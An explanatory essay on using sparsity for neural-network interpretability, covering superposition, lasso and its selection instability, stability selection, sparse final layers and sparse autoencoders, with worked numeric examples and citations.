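# Sparsity as a route to interpretable neural networks, and why the resulting explanations are inconsistent

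## What sparsity is, and what it means for an explanation to be consistent

A vector or matrix is sparse when most of its entries are zero. Statisticians have long used sparsity to make models easier to explain. A formula that uses only five of five hundred inputs is easier to follow than one that uses them all, because the other 495 have exactly zero effect and the reader can ignore them. Neural network researchers have adopted this idea by forcing most values in some part of a network, or in a description of it, to be zero, in the hope that a person can understand what remains.

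A person can often understand what remains of a network after it is made sparse. But the result tends to differ from one attempt to the next, sometimes when only the random numbers at the start of training have changed.

### Activations, weights and directions

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights and applies a simple rule to the results. A common rule is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting vector is the layer's activation for that input, and each entry in it belongs to one neuron. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activation changes with the input.

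With two neurons, an activation is a point on a plane. With several thousand, it is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where the same geometry applies. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as equal parts of the first and the second. Much of the field assumes that networks represent things as directions, so that the further an activation extends along the "royalty" direction, the more royal the word. A feature, in this usage, is a direction that the network itself is thought to use to represent something.

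Some neurons seem to represent a single feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at one particular angle and to little else. They also describe a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images built to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate items, so it isn't detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic, and they make the connections between neurons hard to interpret too. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and no one can consider them separately. Language models have plenty of such neurons. Geva and colleagues, whose count appears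 in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons. Red gets the direction $(1, 0)$, green gets $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue gets $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$, so the directions are evenly spaced around a circle. To measure how much red is in an activation, a later layer multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the red direction and adds up the results.

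- A purely red input gives readings of 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others. The two false readings are interference, and because they are negative a ReLU removes them.
- Red and green together give 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The right colours come through, at half strength.
- All three together cancel out. The activation is $(0, 0)$, exactly what an input with no colour at all would produce.

The scheme works as long as few colours appear at once. The first neuron's activation rises for red and falls for both green and blue, so anyone looking at that neuron alone would struggle to say what it represents.

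*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements through ordinary training. The networks had to compress five invented features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Real layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

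Superposition differs from polysemanticity, which can occur without it. A network with two neurons and only two features could store the features along the diagonals, and both neurons would then respond to both features even though the network has as many neurons as features. Superposition is also still a hypothesis for large networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy ones.

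### L0, L1 and exact zeros

The simplest measure of sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero entries in a vector. For example, $(3, 0, 0, 0.5)$ has an L0 of 2. L0 is hard to minimise directly. Training normally works by following a slope downhill, but L0 has no slope to follow, because a nonzero entry adds 1 to the count however small it gets, and adds 0 only when it reaches zero. Trying every combination of nonzero entries isn't practical either, because $p$ entries have $2^p$ subsets.

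The usual substitute is an L1 penalty, a training cost proportional to the sum of the absolute values. That it produces exact zeros, and doesn't merely make everything smaller, is not obvious. Take a model with two coefficients whose best-fitting values are 3 and 0.5, and suppose the two inputs are unrelated, so that each coefficient can move without affecting the other. Moving a coefficient from its best value $z$ to some other value $b$ costs $\frac{1}{2}(b-z)^2$ in accuracy. Now add a penalty, either L1 or squared, and look for the $b$ with the lowest total:

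| | Cost to minimise | Result for 3 | Result for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | $\frac{1}{2}(b-z)^2 + \lvert b\rvert$ | 2 | 0 |
| Squared penalty | $\frac{1}{2}(b-z)^2 + \frac{1}{2}b^2$ | 1.5 | 0.25 |

As the smaller coefficient leaves zero, accuracy improves at a rate of 0.5 per unit moved. The L1 penalty grows by 1 per unit however close to zero the coefficient is, so it outweighs the gain in accuracy and the coefficient stays at zero. The squared penalty grows more slowly the closer the coefficient is to zero, so some small move always improves accuracy by more than it adds to the penalty. Even making the squared penalty a hundred times heavier only shrinks the coefficients to about 0.03 and 0.005, not to zero.

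Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, named the L1 version the lasso and stated the general rule for unrelated inputs. A squared penalty scales every coefficient by the same factor, while the lasso moves each one towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. The lasso therefore also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, which is why the 3 in the table became a 2. A suitable penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients would have removed the 0.5 and left the 3 unchanged.

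### Where the zeros go

The lasso sets the coefficients of some inputs to zero. The model ignores those inputs for every prediction, and the explanation is the short list of inputs that remain.

In a linear model, deleting a weight is the same as deleting an input. In a deep network the two differ because there are layers in between, so researchers can impose sparsity in two more places. One is the activations, where most units are zero on any given input and the few active ones vary from input to input. The main example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation of a larger network as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. Each of the SAE's hidden units, or latents, is meant to correspond to one feature.

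The weights can also be sparse, in which case the same connections are missing for every input. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with sparse weights on Python code. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also imposed a milder limit on the activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

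Sparse activations do not imply sparse connections. A network could have three units active at a time and still have every unit connected to every other. A circuit is a small part of a network that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. A short post from the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, therefore adds an intermediate notion called circuit sparsity, where most features have no connection to most other features. Setting most weights to zero guarantees circuit sparsity if one treats the network's own units as the features, but according to the post, such models are very expensive to train.

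### Why sparsity should help

Three different arguments lie behind all this, and researchers do not always keep them apart.

The oldest argument for sparsity is that people can only keep a few things in mind at once. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites the psychologist George Miller's finding that humans can handle about seven things at a time, give or take two. It adds that a short model is easier to check for typing errors and to question ("what if this one input had been different?"). More recent estimates are lower. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews experiments in which participants recalled about three chunks when they could not rehearse silently. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex* describes a rival theory in which there is no fixed number, but each extra item makes memory of the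 others less precise.

None of this gives a target for L0. A chunk can be large. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) gives the example of the string CIAFBINSA, which an American can read as three agencies instead of nine separate letters, and concludes that only experiments can settle how sparse an explanation should be. Sparsity also limits only how many latents are active at once. An SAE may use a few dozen latents on one sentence but have tens of thousands in total.

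Existing experiments have found only limited benefits from sparse models with visible workings. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people used models that behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that was to their advantage. Visible workings also made people worse at catching the model's large mistakes, apparently because there was too much to look at. Rudin and colleagues, who strongly favour sparse models, point out that more sparsity does not always make a model more interpretable, and that it is usually the wrong requirement for photographs. For example, a classifier that used only six pixels would be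 sparse but very hard to understand.

The argument about division of labour concerns how the network represents concepts. If a concept is spread over ten neurons, everything that uses it needs ten connections where one would do. Gao and colleagues therefore expect scarce connections to discourage a network from distributing a concept or using more neurons for it than it needs, though this is not guaranteed. When they checked the units of one circuit against general Python code, some had a single meaning throughout and others did not.

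Finally, the world itself may be sparse. Most places in a photograph contain no horizontal edge and no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues use these examples to justify assuming that features are rarely active, an assumption they trace to work on vision in the 1990s. If this holds, a description with few active parts matches the structure of whatever produced the data, as well as being easier to read. It may also be recoverable. A vector compressed into fewer dimensions normally cannot be reconstructed, but it often can be if it was mostly zeros. This is the most important of the arguments, but it has the least direct support. In the toy models, the experimenters made the features sparse, and common features may behave differently from rare ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent features may need cleaner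 directions of their own.

A network can represent more features than it has neurons because each feature is rarely active, and that same rarity gives researchers some hope of separating the features again.

### Three ways to be inconsistent

If networks really contain features, two careful attempts to list them should agree. Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature, but they say that "cat" and "car" seem like features, and "cat plus car" seems like a mixture, partly because the same features form reliably across models. An explanation can be inconsistent in three ways.

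One test is to train again with **a new seed**, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) defines run-to-run consistency as agreement between runs that share their data, design and settings and differ only in these random choices. Differences in the order, scale or sign of the learned vectors don't count, because they don't change what the explanation contains. Changing only the seed is the cleanest of the tests, because the network under study stays the same and a disagreement can't reflect anything about it.

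Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many latents it has, how many can be active at once and which texts it trains on. When these choices differ, disagreement between the resulting explanations is harder to judge. A longer list of latents should contain things that a shorter one lacks, and that isn't a failure. Disagreement is a concern when a choice has no right answer but still changes the conclusion. Rudin and colleagues report an extreme case with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind a prediction. Different methods often highlight different pixels, and it is unclear which map, if any, is correct.

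Suppose we perturb a review by replacing "film" with "movie", and the network's prediction stays the same. If the explanation now cites entirely different reasons, it is suspect but not yet refuted. The network may have reached the same prediction in a different way, in which case a good explanation should change.

The results of all three tests depend on what one compares. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that SAE latents that do not reappear under a new seed can still reflect a small group of dimensions that does. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field without sharing an axis, if one used north and east and the other used north-east and north-west.

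### Readable, consistent, faithful

An explanation is readable if a person can understand it, consistent if it passes the tests above, and faithful if it accurately describes what the network computes. People who find an explanation clear tend to assume it is also consistent and faithful, but counterexamples show that an explanation can have some of these properties without the others.

An explanation can be readable without being consistent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed and matched up their latents. One latent in the first run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its behaviour well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its match in the second run responded, roughly, to odd characters inside longer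 words. The similarity between the two latents' directions was 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

An explanation can be readable and consistent but not faithful to the model it explains. COMPAS is a proprietary formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to it in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues argue that this does not follow, because a variable can matter in the approximation but not in the original. They add that how COMPAS depends on race remains unclear. Refitting an ordinary regression to the same records gives the same coefficients, so changing the random seed would not have exposed the mistake.

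*Faithful but not readable.* The complete table of a network's weights is a perfect description of what it computes, and no help to anyone.

SAEs can recover the true features accurately and still differ from one training run to the next. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. Each run had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the runs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since the comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best-matching latents, while the comparison between runs uses all 160, including the spare ones. But SAEs trained on real networks also have spare latents, and nobody has a list of the true features to identify them.

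Faithfulness therefore needs its own evidence, which researchers usually get by intervening in the network. In an ablation, they replace a unit's activation with zero or with its average and see how the network's behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside a circuit to see whether the behaviour survived, then ablated only the circuit to see whether the behaviour collapsed. Rerunning a method with a new seed doesn't test the network's behaviour in this way. Song and colleagues say run-to-run consistency is "not a substitute for faithfulness", though they want it reported as standard when researchers design, compare or share SAEs.

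## Sparse linear models and why their choice of inputs is unstable

Suppose a doctor uses a linear model to predict how many days patients will stay in hospital. The model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. If the lasso has kept only a handful of measurements, she can work out any prediction by hand, and the short list of measurements and their coefficients is a complete explanation of the model.

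But the doctor probably wants to know which measurements matter for the length of a stay, and she is likely to read the list as the answer. If a slightly different set of patients would have produced a different list, that conclusion about patients is doubtful, even though each list describes its own formula perfectly.

The lasso chooses the list by minimising the squared error plus an L1 penalty:

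$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\sum_{j=1}^{p}b_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}\lvert b_j\rvert$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, $p$ is the number of inputs, $y_i$ is the outcome for observation $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Analysts usually standardise the inputs first, so that each has mean zero and variance one. Otherwise, measuring height in centimetres instead of metres would make its coefficient a hundred times smaller, and the penalty would barely affect it.

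The lasso has no random seed to change, and its objective function has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck, so running it again on the same data selects the same inputs, apart from exact ties and rounding. Testing the stability of its selection therefore requires changing the data slightly.

### Two inputs that are nearly the same

Suppose the outcome is people's waist size and the inputs are their weight on Monday, $x_1$, and their weight on Tuesday, $x_2$, all standardised. In an invented sample, the outcome has a correlation of 0.81 with $x_1$ and 0.80 with $x_2$, and the two weights have a correlation of 0.99 with each other.

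The lasso chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the error and the penalty. Raising $b_2$ from zero reduces the error at a rate equal to the covariance between $x_2$ and the residual, the part of the output the model has not yet explained, and increases the penalty at rate $\lambda$. At the best solution, the covariance between an input and the residual therefore equals $\lambda$ in size if the model uses that input, and is at most $\lambda$ in size if it doesn't.

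Suppose the model uses only $x_1$. The condition for $x_1$ is $0.81 - b_1 = \lambda$, so $b_1 = 0.81 - \lambda$. The covariance between $x_2$ and the unexplained part is then

$$0.80 - 0.99\,(0.81-\lambda) = 0.99\lambda - 0.0019.$$

This is always less than $\lambda$, and it is no lower than $-\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is at least $0.0019/1.99$, or about 0.001. So the lasso predicts waist size from Monday's weight alone for any penalty between about 0.001 and 0.81, and it uses no inputs at penalties of 0.81 and above.

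Now take a second sample in which the first two numbers have swapped, so that Tuesday's weight has the correlation of 0.81. By the same calculation, the lasso uses only Tuesday's weight. Ridge regression, which uses a squared penalty in place of the L1 penalty (here $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j b_j^2$), behaves quite differently:

| | First sample ($b_1$, $b_2$) | Second sample ($b_1$, $b_2$) |
|---|---|---|
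| Lasso, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.71, 0 | 0, 0.71 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.43, 0.34 | 0.34, 0.43 |
| No penalty | 0.90, −0.10 | −0.10, 0.90 |

The last row shows that sparsity is not the only cause of the instability. With no penalty, the coefficients vary even more, because when two inputs move together, the data contain very little information about how much each contributes to the output. The squared penalty resolves this ambiguity by splitting the weight between the two inputs, while the lasso puts all of it on one.

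The two lasso models make almost the same predictions because Monday's and Tuesday's weights are so similar. For a typical person, the predictions differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation of waist size. Someone who checked only the model's accuracy would not notice that the explanation had changed completely.

A swap like this can easily happen in a small sample. If the true correlations are 0.81, 0.80 and 0.99 and the data follow a normal distribution, Tuesday's weight will have the higher correlation in about one in eight samples of a hundred people. It will then enter the model first as the penalty falls from a high value. With ten thousand people, this would practically never happen. More data helps, but the more similar two inputs are, the more data it takes to separate them.

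Rounding can also change which inputs the lasso selects. In *When Can You Trust Feature Selection?*, Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen (2023) gave MATLAB's lasso routine a single observation with an outcome of 1 and two inputs, $1-\epsilon$ and 1. The correct solution uses only the second input, however small $\epsilon$ is. The routine found this solution when $\epsilon$ was 0.001, but it used both inputs at 0.0001 and only the first at 0.000001. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can select the right inputs for every dataset if it reads the numbers to finite precision, however fine. The problem arises for datasets on the boundary between two selections. Their own algorithm never returns a wrong selection, but it never stops running on those datasets.

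### A theorem that sets sparsity against stability

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that no algorithm that discards redundant inputs can be stable under one strict definition of stability. Their earlier paper, *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), contains a short proof for the lasso.

The strict sense is uniform stability, which compares the test errors of a model trained on all the data and a model trained with one observation removed. The stability bound is the largest possible difference between these errors across all training sets, removed observations and test points. For ridge regression, this bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so with enough data no single observation matters much. For the lasso, it doesn't shrink. If the data may contain duplicate inputs, the bound guarantees nothing, because it is at least as large as the worst error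 that the lasso can make on any test point with an outcome of zero, after training on any data without the duplicates.

To prove this, start with the training set and test point $z$ that produce that worst error, and let $w$ be the lasso's coefficients. Since the correct answer is zero, the error is the size of the model's prediction, $w \cdot z$. Duplicate every input, so that each row $x$ becomes $(x, x)$. The model can place $w$ on the first copy or the second with the same fit and penalty.

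Now we add one observation in which the first copy is all zeros, the second copy is $z$ and the outcome is zero. Placing $w$ on the first copy is optimal, because it predicts exactly zero for the new observation and does as well as possible on the rest. If we remove that observation, placing $w$ on the second copy becomes optimal too, and that model predicts $w \cdot z$ for the removed observation. Removing one observation can therefore move the error on a test point from zero to the worst possible value.

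The argument as I've told it here has a gap. After the removal, the first copy is still just as good as the second, so the argument doesn't apply to a solver that always picks the first copy. We can break the tie by making the numbers in the second copy very slightly larger. They then need slightly smaller coefficients, which reduces the penalty, so the lasso will choose the second copy unless the extra observation is there to prevent it.

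The theorem has less bearing on explanations than its title suggests. "Stable" here refers to a model's errors, not to its list of inputs, so uniform stability does not measure what happened in the example of the two weights, where the list changed completely while the predictions hardly changed. The proof also needs a test point that breaks the pattern in the training data, such as a person whose weight is zero on Monday and eighty kilos on Tuesday. Because the theorem considers only the worst case, it does not show how often real data cause problems.

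It also does not rule out short lists of inputs. An analyst who chooses five inputs in advance and fits them by ridge regression gets a model that is both sparse and stable. Sparsity and stability conflict when the algorithm must use the data to choose between interchangeable inputs.

Xu and colleagues also show in the 2008 paper that the lasso guards against small errors in the measurements, although it does not guard against the loss of an observation. If an adversary may shift each input's column of data by a limited amount, the coefficients that minimise the worst resulting error are exactly the ones that a version of the lasso would choose.

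### Sharing the credit and counting votes

The simplest remedy is to stop forcing a choice. The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in 2005, replaces the lasso's penalty with a mixture of the two penalties:

$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}\Big(\alpha\lvert b_j\rvert+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}b_j^2\Big)$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the lasso, and setting it to 0 gives ridge regression. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the coefficients for the two weights are 0.38 and 0.29 in the first sample, and 0.29 and 0.38 in the second. Both weights stay on the list, while an input that is unrelated to either weight and has a correlation below 0.1 with the outcome gets a coefficient of exactly zero. However, the list is longer. If forty inputs measure roughly the same thing, the elastic net may keep most of them, and the reader has to notice that they belong together.

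Another approach is to keep the lasso but run it many times. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, propose the following procedure, which methods for pooling several SAE runs resemble:

1. Draw a random half of the observations.
2. Run the lasso on that half for a range of penalties, and record which inputs it chooses at each one.
3. Repeat with many other random halves.
4. For each input and each penalty, calculate the share of halves in which the lasso chose that input.
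5. Keep the inputs whose share reaches a cutoff, such as 0.8, at any of the penalties.

They tested it on 115 samples of a bacterium, predicting vitamin B2 production from the activity of 4,088 genes. To create inputs that were certainly irrelevant, they shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples. They chose the ordinary lasso's penalty by cross-validation, the usual method, which picks the penalty that predicts best on held-out data. The resulting model included 14 of the shuffled genes. Under stability selection, the four genes with the highest shares were all unshuffled. A variant that also randomly varied the penalty on each gene ranked all six unshuffled genes above the shuffled ones.

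The procedure comes with a guarantee. If the lasso chooses $q$ inputs on average from each half, counting every input it picks at any of the penalties, and the cutoff is $\pi$, the expected number of irrelevant inputs on the final list is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 4,088 inputs, a $q$ of 20 and a cutoff of 0.8, the bound is about 0.16. It assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that all irrelevant inputs are equally likely to be selected. The second assumption is hard to believe when some irrelevant inputs are strongly correlated with relevant ones and others aren't.

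Counting votes has a worse problem with near-duplicates. Many statisticians had remarked that the lasso tends to pick one input from a group of similar ones, and Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved it for a simple case. In their example, the outcome depends on a hidden variable and, slightly less strongly, on a directly observed input. The hidden variable appears in the data only through two equally good proxies, each equal to it plus a little noise. As the sample grows, the probability that the lasso picks one of the proxies first and the directly observed input second approaches 1, and the two proxies are equally likely to be picked.

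Stability selection then gives each proxy a share of about one half, and the weaker input a share of about 1. A cutoff of 0.8 discards the more important variable because the selections are divided between its two proxies. The proof covers only a narrow range of cases, in which the hidden variable is only slightly more important than its rival and the proxies become more exact as the sample grows. But Faletto and Bien also simulated 200 observations with ten proxies, each with a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable. Many weaker inputs again ranked above the proxies, and models built from the top-ranked inputs predicted worse than the plain lasso's for most list lengths.

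Their remedy is to count votes for groups of inputs. If at least one proxy from a group is chosen in nearly every half, the group has a share close to 1, and the model uses an average of the group's members. Someone has to supply the groups or estimate them from the data. The explanation then refers to "body weight" instead of "Tuesday's weight", which is better for most purposes.

### Making the choice predictable

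In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) still select a short list of inputs, but give the lasso a consistent preference among similar ones. They rank the inputs by how well they predict the outcome, using a method that accounts for correlations between inputs. They then multiply the penalty on the input with rank $r$ by $1 - 1/r$, so the top input has no penalty, the second has half the full penalty, the third has two thirds, and inputs far down the ranking have nearly all of it.

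The Stable Lasso and the ordinary lasso were compared on data from 60 mice, with 22,575 genes as inputs and the level of an enzyme as the outcome. Each method was run on random halves of the data. The stability score is 1 if every half produces the same list of genes, and about 0 if the lists agree no more than random ones would. The ordinary lasso scored at most 0.054, and the Stable Lasso scored up to 0.85. At the chosen penalty, the Stable Lasso selected one gene in every half and another in 88% of them.

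This comparison favors the new method because Nouraie and colleagues calculated the ranking once, from all 60 mice, and used it for every half. The top-ranked gene receives no penalty, so it will be on almost every list whether or not it is relevant. The test shows how consistently the lasso follows a fixed ranking, but not whether different mice would have produced the same ranking. They do warn that badly chosen weights can make a method pick the same irrelevant inputs every time. In their main simulation, the most stable method was an older weighted lasso that was very poor at finding the relevant inputs. The Stable Lasso came second for stability and first for accuracy, which is better evidence for it than the mouse data.

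Nobody knows the correct set of genes for the mouse data. One earlier analysis of the same data reported six genes and another reported two, with none in common. The Stable Lasso selects two genes, one from each of those sets.

Reporting the ambiguity may be the most candid response. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) considers four inputs in which the first two are interchangeable, and so are the last two. It recommends reporting all four lists that work, each with one input from each pair, and saying which inputs can substitute for each other. In the waist example, a reader who learns that either weight would do understands more than one who sees only a single lasso model. Reporting every list becomes unwieldy with many groups, since ten interchangeable pairs allow 1,024 lists.

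### A sparse last layer on a deep network

Many deep networks end in a linear model. An image classifier turns a photograph into a long activation vector, and its last layer calculates a score for each class as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) replaces this layer with a sparse one, fitted with the elastic net, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

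On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the classifier's original layer used all 2,048 entries for every class. The sparse layer needed only 20 to 30 per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. The sparse layer relied mostly on the ten entries with the largest weights for each class. Its accuracy was 69.8% with only those entries and 10.8% without them. For the original layer, the figures were 58.5% and 55.2%, so a list of its top ten entries would have been a poor guide to its behaviour.

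People predicted the model's scores more accurately with the sparse layer. Wong and colleagues showed participants pictures representing five of the entries the layer used to score a class, without naming the class, then asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for it. Participants were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

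The sparse layer explains a new model, and the original one only indirectly. In one case, though, a finding about the new model also held for the original, a language model trained to detect toxic comments without being swayed by mentions of religion or nationality. The sparse layer's list suggested that the model now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments made the sparse version classify them as non-toxic 74% of the time, and the original version 62% of the time.

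The main experiments do not test whether the lists are repeatable. They include no refit on a different sample of photographs and no second network trained from a new seed, and later work does not seem to include either test. There is some reason to expect similar lists from a refit on different photographs, because the elastic net spreads weight across similar entries and ImageNet has over a million photographs.

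Sparse explanations would be harder to compare between networks trained from different random seeds. The inputs in the waist example had fixed meanings, so anyone could see that Monday had replaced Tuesday. But a network learns the inputs to its last layer, so the 300th input in one network has no particular connection to the 300th in another. Before comparing two lists of inputs, someone would have to work out what each one represents, and a polysemantic input may represent several unrelated things.

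## How sparse autoencoders turn activations into readable features

Making the last layer sparse doesn't make the neurons easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the neurons with latents, in the hope that each latent has a single meaning.

### From activation to reconstruction

Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model that appears in several experiments below, has activations with 2,304 entries. In one of those experiments, the SAEs had 73,728 latents, 32 times as many. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. An SAE processes an activation $x$ in three steps:

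1. The encoder multiplies each entry of $x$ by the matching entry of a latent's encoder vector, adds up the results and adds a constant. Doing this for every latent gives a list of scores, $p = W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$.
2. A sparsity rule $f$ sets nearly all the scores to zero, leaving $z = f(p)$. Perhaps 160 of the 73,728 latents remain active.
3. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by its decoder vector and adds up the results, giving the reconstruction $\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$.

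Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss. In the original version, the loss is

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\lvert z_j\rvert.$$

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and the second is an L1 penalty on the latents. Training uses no labels for what each latent should mean, and it does not change the language model.

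If the decoder vectors were fixed, choosing $z$ would be a lasso problem, with the activation as the outcome and the decoder vectors as the inputs. But an SAE also learns the decoder vectors, and it calculates $z$ in a single pass instead of searching for the best one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives every decoder vector a length of 1. Otherwise an SAE could halve every $z_j$ and double every $d_j$, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

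### Four sparsity rules

Suppose an SAE has only four latents, and the encoder has calculated their scores for two activations:

| | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5, 2, 0.9, −1 | 1.5, 0.4, 0.2, −2 |
| ReLU | 5, 2, 0.9, 0 | 1.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK, $k=2$ | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, $k=2$ | 5, 2, 0.9, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.8, 0.3, 1, 1 | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0, 0 |

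ReLU sets only the negative scores to zero, so sparsity depends on the L1 penalty, which trains the encoder to produce few positive ones. As with the lasso, the penalty also shrinks the scores that remain positive.

TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores on each activation. This fixes L0 directly, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies a TopK SAE to a network trained on neural recordings, uses only the reconstruction error as its loss. TopK's drawback is that a simple input gets as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK instead applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so the first activation in the table can use three latents and the second only one.

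JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, learned during training. It keeps scores above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. In the table, it sets the second activation's score of 1.5 to zero but keeps its score of 0.4, because the two latents have different thresholds.

### Why latents might match features

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. It doesn't measure whether the latents are meaningful, so we need a separate reason to expect them to match the network's features, and that reason depends on the features being rarely active.

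In the network that stores three colours in two neurons, red, green and blue are directions evenly spaced around a circle. An input with one unit each of red and green produces the activation $(1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$. An SAE that has learned the three directions must work out the amount of each colour from this activation, but two numbers can't determine three unknowns. Because the three directions add up to zero, adding the same amount of every colour leaves the activation unchanged. Two units of red, two of green and one of blue therefore reconstruct it just as exactly as the correct answer does. If amounts can't be negative, the correct answer is the exact reconstruction with the fewest active colours and the smallest L1 penalty.

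An SAE also has to learn the directions. If it learned the three opposite directions, pointing away from red, green and blue, it could still reconstruct every activation, but a purely red input would need two latents at strength 1 instead of one. An input with red and green would need one latent instead of two, because the sum of red and green points exactly away from blue. The L1 penalty is therefore lower on average for the true directions if single colours are more common than pairs. If pairs were more common, the SAE would do better with a latent for "red and green".

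Even with the right directions, a simple encoder may get the amounts wrong. An encoder that uses the colour directions themselves gives red and green a score of 1/2 each, as in the first section, so the reconstruction is only half as long as it should be. Better methods exist for finding sparse combinations, though solving the problem exactly is intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network cannot read.

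They had first tried a more direct approach, training language models with such sparse activations that superposition was impossible. Even in the extreme case, where only one neuron could be active at a time, neurons still had several meanings, because a neuron with several meanings can give a lower prediction loss than a neuron with one. Suppose there are four equally common situations, each with its own correct next word, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only the first situation, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its probability equally among three words elsewhere, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it is on for two situations and off for the other two, the model always splits its probability equally between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. An SAE avoids this particular incentive because it is trained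 to reconstruct activations, not to predict words.

### The results that made SAEs popular

Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activations, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. They argued that its typical latent was interpretable, and that some latents affected the model's output in specific ways that no single neuron did. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently pursued the same idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). The latents found in this early work included ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

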